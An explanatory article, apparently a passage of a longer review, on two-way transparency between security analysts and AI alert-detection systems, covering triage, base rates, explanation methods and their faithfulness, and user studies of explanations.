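# Two-way transparency between security analysts and AI detection systems

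## Security alerts, mixed initiative and two-way transparency

Organisations log activity on their computer networks, and software searches the logs for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds any. A security analyst then decides whether the alert is harmless, needs investigation or is an attack, a step called alert triage. Two-way transparency, or mutual transparency, means designing this process so that each side can see the other's relevant reasoning, uncertainty and intentions. The detection system, meaning any automated part that raises, scores or investigates alerts, shows the analyst why it reached a verdict and how uncertain that verdict is. The analyst gives the system what they know, suspect and doubt in a form it can use. There is plenty of research on disclosure from system to analyst but little on the reverse.

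### One alert, from detection to containment

Most of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Suppose an accounts clerk who has only ever signed in from Leeds on weekdays signs in at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no office. The login is recorded in a log, and logs from many machines go to a central security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which stores and cross-references them. A rule in the platform, or a statistical profile of the clerk's past behaviour, marks the login as odd, and an alert appears in a queue. The platform also receives data from intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic, and from endpoint detection and response tools, which monitor individual laptops and servers.

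A tier 1 analyst, usually junior, opens the alert and checks the device, the address, whether the clerk passed the second login step, and perhaps the holiday calendar. If the clerk is at a conference abroad, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the login, she escalates it to tier 2, where a colleague investigates further, for example by checking which mailboxes the account opened next or whether the same address tried other accounts. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats that no alert has caught. To contain the damage, analysts disable the account and end its open sessions, often through a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which runs prepared sequences of actions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes these tiers and tools in a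 survey of research since 2015, with 87 studies at its core.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, then used it to scan at least 250 outside machines and make 1,069 attempts to log in to web services. The paper's timeline lists about 1,100 alerts. Nearly all of them concern what the compromised server did afterwards, and none marks the database connection or the download. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, confirmed that the download was malicious, suspended related servers and closed off access to the database. On 23 December they restored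 an image of the server for forensic work and shut it down. Across 227 successful attacks over twenty years, the security operations center detected about two-thirds on the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

### Rare attacks and the base-rate problem

A detection system can flag a harmless event as an attack (a false positive) or fail to flag a real attack (a false negative). Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate is very different from the share of flagged events that turn out to be harmless, though the two are easy to confuse.

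Take 100,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks, and screen them with a classifier that has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags about 10 real attacks (9.9 on average) and 1% of the other 99,990, which makes about 1,000 harmless alerts. So an analyst who opens a flagged alert has roughly a 1% chance of finding an attack, even though the classifier sounds 99% accurate. In general, if p is the share of alerts that come from attacks, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

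P(attack | flagged) = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

With p at 0.0001, better sensitivity hardly helps, because a classifier that caught every attack would still mix 10 real alerts with 1,000 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.01%, for half the alerts to be real. The classifier is still useful because it cuts the queue from 100,000 to about 1,010, but that leaves many alerts that need judgment. Ndichu and colleagues recount that Axelsson formalised this problem for intrusion detection, and that two decades later it still drives alert fatigue, the decline in attention and decision quality that comes with a stream of mostly worthless alerts. Tired analysts skim by severity score or write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, and a capable attacker can use those rules to avoid detection.

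The 10 in 100,000 is realistic. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement by Yang and colleagues, who linked about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks after analysing 115 million network alerts that the Illinois SOC logged between 2018 and 2022. The SOC's nine members faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 an automatic router dealt with some of them. Other organisations may see a different rate, because this is one SOC with an unusually open network, and the data leave out alerts from individual machines. The rate also counts alerts rather than attacks: 0.01% of 115 million is more than 10,000 alerts, in a period with 11 successful attacks, because a single intrusion can set off a thousand alerts.

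Stricter filtering would shorten the queue but increase false negatives, which are already a problem, since 4 of the 11 attacks could not be detected from network alerts. A missed attack can harm an organisation far more than a wasted quarter of an hour. Designers of alert filters therefore usually set a limit on missed attacks first, typically below 2% in production according to Ndichu and colleagues, and then suppress as many alerts as that limit allows.

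For two-way transparency, the kinds of harmless alerts matter more than their number. Yang and colleagues classed at least 27% of the alerts as attack attempts, which were hostile but failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the system correctly matched a security event but the organisation had a legitimate explanation for it. Examples would be an outdated version of Java that the firm keeps for an old application, or the clerk at the conference. In these cases the system lacks a fact about the organisation, which better analysis of the same logs may never supply. A feed from the travel calendar can sometimes supply it without an analyst. But many such facts are known only to particular people or come up in a conversation with the clerk's manager, and then the system can get them only from the person who found out.

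### Mixed initiative

In mixed-initiative work, either the person or the machine can start, interrupt or hand over a step. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a paper on military human-machine teams, distinguishes several grades of mixed initiative, following a 1999 account by Allen, Guinn and Horvitz. At the low end, the software reports critical information as it arises, or asks for clarification when a situation is uncertain. At a higher grade, it takes over in predefined circumstances, such as when the operator is overloaded, and returns control once the subtask is complete. At the highest grade, it monitors the task continuously and decides for itself whether to step in, based on its own capabilities, the person's capabilities and the other demands on its resources.

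All of these have a counterpart in the clerk's case. A system at a low level raises the alert and asks whether the clerk is travelling. One at a higher level locks the account if nobody has opened the alert within ten minutes, then returns the case to the analyst. One at the top level would use expected-utility rules to decide when to take the initiative, weighing the harm of a stolen account against the harm of locking out a clerk who has a payment to make.

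Security researchers Haack, Fink and colleagues (2009) took up the idea in *Mixed-Initiative Cyber Security*, which addressed organisations whose networks had become connected through mergers and shared services, so that one firm's defensive action could damage its partners. They argued that defence needs both people, who are adaptable but slow, and machines, which are fast but narrow. Their proposal, Cooperative Infrastructure Defense, combined swarms of simple software agents with logical reasoning agents and human insight. People and agents would work out security policy through dialogue and share control across company boundaries, without exposing proprietary information. The researchers held that deploying an automated defence does not absolve people of responsibility. *Ant-Based Cyber Security* (Haack, Fink and colleagues, 2011) reported proof-of-concept implementations in which administrators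 gave guidance while lower-level agents handled tasks that people could not do fast enough.

In *Mixed-initiative security agents*, Greenstadt, Afroz and colleagues (2009) reached a similar position by considering the difficulty of security decisions, which depend on context, need specialised knowledge that changes quickly, and involve complex risk analysis. User studies had found that people make these decisions badly because they lack information and human rationality is limited. Automated solutions were often too rigid, and when they failed they left users more confused than before. That last point still counts against full automation, even if the automation is usually right, because somebody has to take over when it is wrong.

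Later designs involved analysts more deeply in detection. In 2015, Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues described a display of network traffic in which analysts and software agents annotate the same events (*Principles for Human-Centered Interaction Design, Part 2*). In their example, one agent colours all traffic from addresses that have been scanning the network, and another colours the sources of a flood of requests. The analysts use the colours to form a hypothesis, for instance that the flood is a distraction from a quieter attack, and they can direct agents to tag further events. The paper contrasts this with handing whole tasks to either analysts or agents, which creates a single point of failure and shuts the other party out. In *Synergistic Architecture for Human-Machine Intrusion Detection*, Ben-Asher and Yu (2017) wanted analysts to be able to influence every component of detection,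 including what evidence the system collects and how it draws inferences. They argued that the analyst should control detection and supply context about the organisation's mission, instead of filtering out false alerts at the end of the process. Both papers support their designs with arguments and illustrations, which don't establish whether analysts catch more attacks this way.

### Two models of transparency

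Shared control depends on each party being able to tell what the other is doing. The two best-known models of what this requires come from research on military robots, and security work has borrowed from them.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, complained that researchers had mostly reduced transparency to explanations of odd behaviour or reliability figures. He split it into information about the machine, which he called robot-to-human, and information about the person, which he called robot-of-human. The robot-to-human part has four models. The intentional model covers what the system is for and how it will behave in general, including whether it might ever override a person. The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities in this context and its errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers the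 conditions around it. Lyons illustrates the use of the analytical model with an operator who knows that a robot relies on ground sensors. If the operator learns that someone has compromised those sensors, they know when to take manual control.

The robot-of-human part consists of a teamwork model, which sets out who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the machine currently has, and a human state model, which covers the person's workload, stress or fatigue. In both parts of the framework, the machine presents information to the person. People sometimes cite the framework as transparency in both directions, but this is true only in the sense that the information concerns both parties. A SOC tool built on the robot-of-human part might display "tier 2 is investigating this account; analyst workload high", but this would not include anything the analyst believes about the login.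 Lyons and Havig followed up in 2014 with methods for fostering shared awareness and shared intent, and noted that how to represent the information for that purpose was still an open question.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, worked from a theory of situation awareness by Endsley, who divided a person's grasp of a changing situation into perceiving its elements, comprehending what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The model of Chen and colleagues lists what a machine should show to support each of these:

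- Level 1: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3: the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty in the prediction.

In the clerk's case, level 1 is "proposes to lock this account", level 2 is "new country, new device, unusual hour", and level 3 is "probably a stolen password; if not, locking will interrupt the clerk's work". Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not build on one another, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

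Transparency is meant to produce calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the system's reliability. Chen and colleagues sort an operator's decisions by whether the machine is right and whether the operator goes along with it. Accepting a correct suggestion or overriding a wrong one is a success. Rejecting a correct suggestion is disuse, and accepting a wrong one is misuse, which is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A transparent interface should reduce both failures, so "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". Transparency should lower people's trust in a poor system.

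In 2014 this model covered transparency in only one direction, from machine to operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extended it so that person and machine each share their goals, reasoning and projections, and keep each other informed about their parts of a joint task. They are still not equals, because the person has privileged input into the machine's decisions, while the machine can only inform the person's. The paper also explains how disclosure by the machine can prompt disclosure by the person. For example, a planning agent shows that it has considered constraints x, y and z, and the operator, who has read an intelligence report the agent cannot access, tells it to ignore z. If the agent had shown only its plan, the operator might never have realised that it had taken z into account.

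The experiments that the paper reviews tested only disclosure from machine to person. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, college students accepted or rejected plans from a simulated agent that managed unmanned vehicles. They performed best when the display covered all three levels, and they were no slower. A near-replication by Stowers and colleagues also found the best performance with the fullest display, but responses took longer. In a convoy simulation, however, more information did not always help. A software agent named RoboLeader recommended route changes. Adding a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made participants less complacent and better at choosing routes when they knew little about the alternatives. Also showing the age of the information, which was hard to interpret, undid the gain. The paper says that the effect of disclosure from person to machine on the team "remains to be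 seen".

### What each side could disclose

Applied to a SOC, the two models suggest five things worth disclosing, whether by the analyst or the AI detection system: evidence, hypothesis, confidence, intention and limits.

| | Detection system to analyst | Analyst to detection system |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | New country, new device, login at 03:00 | The clerk's travel booking; mail logs opened and found clean |
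| Hypothesis | Stolen password | The clerk is at a conference |
| Confidence | 70% likely to be hostile | Fairly sure, but the clerk has not answered the phone |
| Intention | Lock the account in ten minutes unless someone objects | Reach the clerk's manager before anyone locks anything |
| Limits | Only three weeks of login history for this clerk | Has not checked the payment system |

The items in the left-hand column mostly just need to be displayed, since the system already computes most of them, though its account of them may not be accurate. The right-hand column takes the analyst's time to fill in. An analyst working through a long queue will not write five entries for every alert, and a design that requires them will get empty fields or careless entries. The 2018 paper suggested a chat box for the operator's side, and acknowledged that it would need either extensive training for the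 person or robust language understanding in the agent. Language models have since made robust language understanding much easier to obtain, but analysts have no more time in a shift than before.

### Automation, augmentation and collaboration

Transparency is distinct from autonomy. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. A system that locks the clerk's account unless someone objects within ten minutes is at level 6. The scale shows who decides, but not whether the person who can object is able to see the system's reason for locking the account or tell it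 about the conference.

Research on SOCs often uses a coarser division into three modes, which Ndichu and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Chhetri, Tariq and others. In automation, the system screens alerts on its own, without feedback from people while it runs. In augmentation, it adds information to the analyst's work, for example a score or a summary, and the analyst decides. Collaboration requires that the analyst's feedback changes what the system does and that the system's output changes what the analyst does. Gao and colleagues define collaboration more strictly, as people and AI agents sharing authority and making joint decisions over extended periods.

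Ndichu and colleagues classify 55 of the 87 core studies as automation, 25 as augmentation and 7 as collaboration, and they conclude that collaboration is largely unrealised. Of the 30 studies on correlation, which groups related alerts into one incident, 29 are automation and none is collaboration. Triage has the most collaborative studies, with 4 out of 26. They assigned these labels without a second independent coding, so a few studies could well belong to a different mode, but moving a few would not change the overall pattern.

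If anything, the 7 is too high as a count of two-way transparency. It includes two papers on a method for testing SOCs by injecting synthetic attacks, and a vendor's trial of a language-model assistant with novice analysts. DeepCASE fits better because analysts give the system information that changes its behaviour. They label clusters of similar event sequences, and each label then applies to the whole cluster. However, a label records only the analyst's verdict, which is the least informative part of what the analyst knows. If an analyst marks the clerk's login as harmless, the system won't have the reason from the label alone the next time the clerk flies to a conference.

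## How the detection system explains an alert

An explanation is whatever the detection system shows about why it reached a verdict. For the clerk's login at three in the morning, this could be a chart of the details that raised the risk score, a statement of what would have prevented the alert, a diagram of connected events or a short paragraph. These methods need different data and leave out different things. Any of them can give an explanation that sounds right to an analyst but doesn't describe what produced the verdict.

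### Feature attribution

Suppose a classifier gives the login a risk score of 70 out of 100. Feature attribution divides that score among the model's inputs, called features, such as "new country" and "new device". The standard approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each member adds. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula. Let d be the number of features, S any set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) the score to expect from the model when it has only the features in S. The contribution of feature i is

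φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight, which makes φᵢ the average change over every order in which the features could arrive.

Two features can be considered in only two orders. Suppose the model scores a login at 10 when the country and device are both usual, 30 when only the country is new, 20 when only the device is new, and 70 when both are new. The country adds 20 points if it is considered first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if it is considered second (from 20 to 70), so its contribution is the average, 35. The device adds 10 or 40, so its contribution is 25. The two contributions total 60, which is the difference between the scores for a usual login and one where both features are new.

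The analyst sees two bars, at 35 and 25. The bars don't show that half of the 60 points come from the combination, since the country alone would add only 20 and the device alone only 10. Nobody could work out from the chart that the model would give a low score to a clerk at home with a new laptop.

Besides the login, the method needs a model it can query many times and a rule for filling in a feature that S leaves out. The example above fills in the clerk's usual value. Another common rule averages over past logins that match the features in S. Suppose 1% of the firm's logins come from a new country, 5% from a new device and 0.5% from both. Half of the logins from new countries then also involve a new device, so the country alone gives an expected score of 50 instead of 30. The device alone gives 25, and when S contains neither feature the expected score is about 11. The contributions become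 roughly 42 for the country and 17 for the device, so the device now looks much less important, even though the login and the model are the same as before.

Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because d features form 2^d sets. Tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of these sets or use shortcuts designed for one type of model.

### Counterfactuals

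A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the verdict. Suppose the system raises an alert at any score above 50. The clerk's login would have scored 30 from a known device, so one counterfactual explanation is "a login from a known device would not have raised an alert." Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate. Here the analyst might check whether the IT department has just issued the clerk a new laptop.

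The method needs the model, the alert threshold and limits on what may change, since without limits it can propose a login that could never occur. Often any of several changes would prevent the alert. A login from Leeds on the new device would also have stayed below the threshold, with a score of 20. An analyst who sees only one of the two alternatives may think it is the only one.

A counterfactual can also change only the features that the model takes as input. If the classifier has no input for travel, a counterfactual cannot include "if the clerk were at a conference", even though that fact would settle the case.

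### A highlighted provenance graph

The login is a single record, but an intruder who then uses a server leaves many more records in its audit logs. These logs record which programs each process started, which files it read and which addresses it contacted. A provenance graph represents this activity, with processes, files and addresses as nodes and events as the edges between them. An explanation can highlight the edges that most influenced the verdict.

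*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds this kind of explanation to KAIROS, an existing detector. KAIROS goes through the log in order and predicts the type of each event, such as a read or a write, from the history of the process and file involved. A large prediction error marks the event as unusual. KAIROS adds up these errors over 15-minute windows, links suspicious windows that involve the same processes or files, and raises an alert with a graph of the incident. That graph can be dense, and it does not show which events triggered the alert.

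PROVEX applies three explanation algorithms to up to 25 of the most unusual events in each window. GraphMask looks for a small set of edges that would keep the anomaly score high on their own. GNNExplainer looks for the influential edges around a single event. Methods like these could select different edges when their starting values change slightly, especially if the log contains several redundant paths. Dhanuka and Rastogi therefore built a third explainer, which learns a range of plausible answers to estimate how uncertain each edge's importance is. PROVEX does not yet show these estimates to the analyst.

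The researchers tested the system on one attack from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US defence research agency. On a scale from 0 to 1, GraphMask gave a weight of 0.85 to the web server starting a command shell, 0.79 to the shell's use of a file in a temporary folder, and 0.72 to its connection to an outside address. These match the known steps of the attack. When the researchers deleted the first of these edges and ran the detector again, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Deleting the other two lowered the score by 52% and 41%, which also removed the alert in both cases. Deleting two edges with weights of about 0.1 made almost no difference.

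The method needs detailed audit logs and access to the detector's internals, and it takes tens of seconds per alert. It highlights events but ignores attributes such as user IDs and command names, and it produces no counterfactuals. It also cannot show whether the detector is right. In a window after the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events, and PROVEX highlighted unusual activity such as a maintenance process. A careful analyst might recognise the mistake from this, but a hurried one could take the highlighting as confirmation. *PROVEX* shows that the explanations track the detector in one attack, but no analysts took part in a formal test, so the greater analyst trust promised in the title remains untested.

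### A written rationale

A language model can explain the login in a sentence: the account signed in from a new country, on an unfamiliar device and far outside the clerk's working hours, which suggests a stolen password. It needs the alert and whatever background the designer puts in the prompt. Ndichu and colleagues describe PAIEL, a system by Kaneko and others that adds network protocol details and other context to the prompt. Analysts judged PAIEL's explanations more accurate and actionable than a baseline model's.

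Prose is easy to read and can combine details that a bar chart would list separately. It can also include a probability, though that number may be unreliable. A prose explanation may also omit factors that determined the verdict and include factors that did not.

Some designs reduce this problem by taking the decision away from the language model. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tested the idea outside security, on 260 incidents with abnormal telemetry readings. Conventional detectors correctly identified the cause in 90% of them. Four language models running on local hardware did so in 47–59%, even when given the detectors' evidence. When the detectors decided and the models only wrote the explanation, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed automatic checks against the evidence, and none contradicted the detectors' verdict. But the explanations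 were often vague. The smallest model quoted a measurement in 14% of its explanations, and the largest in 65%.

*MARS* (2026) makes malware scores partly traceable. A language model lists claims, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula outside the model turns them into a score. An analyst can retrace the calculation from claims to score but can't see why the model chose a particular severity. The model may also choose a different severity on the next run.

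### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it seems reasonable to the reader, without being faithful to what produced the verdict. Suppose the classifier flagged the clerk's login mainly because the same address had just tried forty other accounts, but the explanation mentions only the foreign country. The analyst finds a conference there in the clerk's calendar and closes the alert. An explanation like this is worse than none, because it leads her to dismiss the alert on the basis of the wrong check.

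Language models are prone to this because they can produce a convincing justification for almost any verdict. *MARS* cites Turpin and others, who showed that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer. It also cites Lanham and others, who altered the reasoning text and found that models' reliance on it varied by task and model. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to keep their explanations consistent with an automatic checker's output. In a programming task, the training reached 98.6% on its own measure and the structured claims were correct, but the surrounding prose described unrelated algorithms.

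Numerical methods can be unfaithful too. *SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, found that every explanation method it investigated diverged from the model it was meant to explain. To save computation, the methods assumed that features were independent and that their effects added up, and the second assumption caused more of the divergence. The clerk's login violates both assumptions, because new countries and new devices tend to occur together and their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) also reports that explanation methods contradicted each other on real intrusion data, and that correlated features and training settings added to the inconsistency.

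The usual test of faithfulness is to remove evidence and see what happens to the verdict. It has two standard measures:

- Comprehensiveness is the original score minus the score without the evidence that the explanation cites. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the original score minus the score with only that evidence. Lower is better.

An explanation of the clerk's alert that cites only the new country has a comprehensiveness of 50 points, because the score falls from 70 to 20 without the country. That seems good, but its sufficiency is 40 points, because the country alone gives a score of only 30, so the explanation has left out something important. PROVEX scored 0.82 for comprehensiveness and 0.15 for sufficiency, out of a maximum of 1. Another passage of the paper defines sufficiency the opposite way, so that higher is better, which is a common source of confusion in this literature.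 Comprehensiveness can be negative when removing the cited evidence makes the model more confident, as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out.

A good test also removes evidence at random for comparison, which PROVEX did not do systematically. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of medical risk prediction, included this comparison. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased the measurements that the written rationale cited and ran the prediction again. As they erased more, agreement with the original prediction fell steadily, eventually to below chance. Erasing the same number of measurements at random barely changed agreement. The rationales had therefore cited evidence that the model used. Written explanations can be faithful, but each system needs its own test.

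Removal tests also have a weakness. A login with no country is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about real logins. Other tests rest on other assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that validating faithfulness is still an open problem and that results vary between tasks and models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that feature attributions were more faithful than explanations from prompted language models, but given the Sandia results, both methods are imperfect.

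One way to avoid inaccurate explanations is to use a model simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a short list of rules. In a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners for *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, 18 said they used models of this type, including 9 who used nothing else. A rule in a SIEM platform that flags any login from a new country has no hidden reasoning to misreport, but it cannot recognise subtler patterns.

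Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only how the system treated its data, and attackers can influence that data.

### The Sandia deployment

Finding out whether explanations help analysts requires studying people, because tests on models cannot show it. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot that Sandia ran with its own security team. Disclosure ran from the system to the analyst. The system classified PDFs and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain. A new tool used TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for models built from decision trees, to list the ten most influential features, with red bars for those that pointed to malware and green bars for those that pointed away from it.

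Eleven analysts took part, with a different one as the main responder each week. To observe them without interrupting their work, the researchers added code to the file-scanning application that recorded clicks and mouse movements over the explanations. They also extracted existing records from the incident-tracking system showing who had viewed each alert, when, and whether someone had promoted it to an "event" for deeper investigation. They replaced usernames with coded aliases. Logging ran for 36 days before and 43 days after the tool's introduction. The study compared the new explanation display with an older one already in place, so it did not test whether having explanations is better than having none.

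The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, of which analysts promoted 17 to events. They opened the old explanations in 2 of the 9 events before the change and the new ones in 2 of the 8 events after it. Events with an opened explanation took 85 minutes on average before the change and 724 after, but each average covers two events, and one of the later ones stayed open for almost a day. One analyst returned the researchers' 16-item questionnaire on trust and satisfaction.

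Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts seldom used the tools and that the tools did not make their decisions more accurate. The evidence for low use is fairly good, but it covers only the promoted events and leaves out the other 2,817 alerts, where an explanation might have helped someone dismiss a false alarm. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The researchers did not know which files were malicious, so they measured whether analysts agreed with the classifier. Analysts opened an explanation in four events. They agreed with the classifier in three, and in the fourth its output was "uncertain". These data could not have shown a real improvement in accuracy. An earlier account, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), credited the tools with "increasing trust" based on the same single questionnaire; the 2022 paper says only that they were intended to increase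 it.

Analysts made little use of the explanations, partly because these were in a collapsible menu in the scanning application, outside the main dashboard. The researchers held a one-day training session, but some analysts missed it and gave that as their reason for not using the tool. More fundamentally, checking the classifier was not part of an analyst's job. Automatic defences had already dealt with the easy malware, and several good detectors often gave conflicting verdicts on the remaining files. Working out why one detector had reached its verdict took time that an analyst could spend looking at the file.

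The people who maintained the classifier were more interested. In interviews, all three said the display left out the classifier's confidence, which they considered the most important information after the verdict. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" were obscure, and the display did not show what in the file had triggered a feature. The main maintainer also trusted analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If analysts accept a classifier's wrong verdicts and maintainers retrain it on them, its mistakes become training data. This is a risk for any design that sends analysts' judgments back to the system.

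### Four explanation styles compared

In the Sandia pilot, analysts could ignore the explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025), who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead put explanations directly into a simulated alert dashboard. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with IT security backgrounds each classified 16 alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive, using recommendations from a fixed template based on a GPT model. Two senior analysts had determined the correct answers in advance. Again, disclosure went only from the system to the participants.

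Every participant used each of four explanation styles for four alerts, in varying order. The confidence display showed the system's certainty as bars and shading. The rationale gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences. The counterfactual panel showed what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar, with a rationale that participants could open underneath.

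| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed initial decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were more accurate with counterfactuals and the hybrid than with confidence displays and rationales, and these differences were statistically significant. The difference between counterfactuals and the hybrid was not significant. It was about 4 decisions out of 96, since 24 people each judged four alerts per style. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Rationales were the quickest to use, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically.

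Every arm of the study included explanations, so it offers some evidence that certain styles work better than others, but none that any style works better than a recommendation alone. Rajhans also does not report how often the recommendations were correct, so readers cannot tell whether participants improved on the system or would have done better by following it.

Rajhans calls the trust measure "trust calibration", but it is a questionnaire score for how much participants trusted the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so a score of 77.9 is good only if the system is reliable. The figure for changed decisions has a similar problem, because it counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right.

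Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did include a comparison without explanations. Their 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the help of two conventional types of machine-learning model. The cases concerned fraud, credit and other risks, not network security. The researchers tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in missing features. None reliably improved accuracy compared with no explanation, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Three versions made participants noticeably more confident. The version that did best on a removal test of faithfulness was rated least clear, so designers cannot assume that a more faithful chart will be easier to use.

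The researchers see a risk of automation bias because confidence rose while accuracy did not change. Higher confidence alone does not prove that people followed wrong advice, but an earlier Sandia experiment on spam detection, with participants from outside security, came closer to showing that. Smith and colleagues report that when the model was right 88% of the time, participants using most types of explanation display caught less of the spam the model had missed than participants did without an explanation. The charts apparently made a wrong "not spam" verdict more persuasive.

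### What analysts say they want

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people with at least a year's experience in a SOC and interviewed 24 analysts (9 in tier 1, 11 in tier 2 and 4 in tier 3). They recruited through professional forums and contacts, who passed the invitation on, so the sample probably over-represents well-connected people. The survey included pictures of mock dashboards, and some interviewees commented on explanations that a GPT model had written.

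During triage, the interviewees mostly wanted a short summary, concrete indicators such as a known malicious domain, and a recommendation, rather than feature scores. "What I need most are straightforward next steps," one said. They also wanted to see how an alert related to others, since a phishing email and a later change of account privileges may belong to the same attack. Senior analysts had more use for the model's internals, especially after an incident. Many participants would accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and gave evidence.

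Rastogi and colleagues derive a curve from the interviews in which trust rises with the amount of explanation, then falls when there is too much. The curve fits the complaints about overload, but the researchers based it on trust scores they assigned to interviewees' remarks and did not measure trust itself. Their example scores, however, keep rising, from 4 or 5 for little explanation to 8 or 9 for a lot. They also mention a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, but they don't report the number of participants or the effect on accuracy.

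Preferences like these are useful for designing something that analysts will open, and the Sandia tool shows what happens otherwise, but they are poor evidence of better decisions. People can report that an explanation felt clear or saved time, but they usually cannot tell which of their closed alerts were real attacks, because nobody investigates those again. An explanation that feels helpful may also make checking seem unnecessary. A recommended next step saves the analyst some thought, which helps when the system is right but is dangerous when it is wrong. In Rajhans's study, participants made better decisions with counterfactuals than with rationales but had to work harder for them, and a tired analyst might well choose the rationale. The willingness to trade accuracy for explanation is especially risky in a SOC, where the lost accuracy could mean a missed intrusion.

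A convincing test of explanations would give analysts the same alerts with and without them, include cases where the system is wrong, and compare the analysts' decisions with known answers. Even a large trial may not isolate the explanation's effect. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), for example, participants saw a short rationale together with the agent's verdict, its accuracy and a reordered queue.

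One analyst interviewed complained that a popular detection platform "doesn't have the organizational perspective". No explanation method can provide that perspective by itself, and its absence also causes benign triggers.

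## How the detection system reports its uncertainty

A risk score of 70% doesn't show why the system is unsure about the clerk's login, and the analyst's best next step depends on the reason. The evidence may be ambiguous, the case may be unlike anything in the training data, or some logs may be missing.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar or incomplete

Evidence is ambiguous when similar cases have turned out both ways. For example, some logins from a new country on a new device come from thieves, and others come from clerks attending conferences. Studying the login record longer won't show which it is, but calling the account's owner might.

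An unfamiliar case differs from an ambiguous one. Suppose staff have just begun to sign in with a new type of security key that never appeared in the training data. The classifier will still produce a score, but the score is an extrapolation, and the analyst should not rely on it when examining the login. Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, cite a survey by Hendrickx and others that distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons for a system to withhold a verdict.

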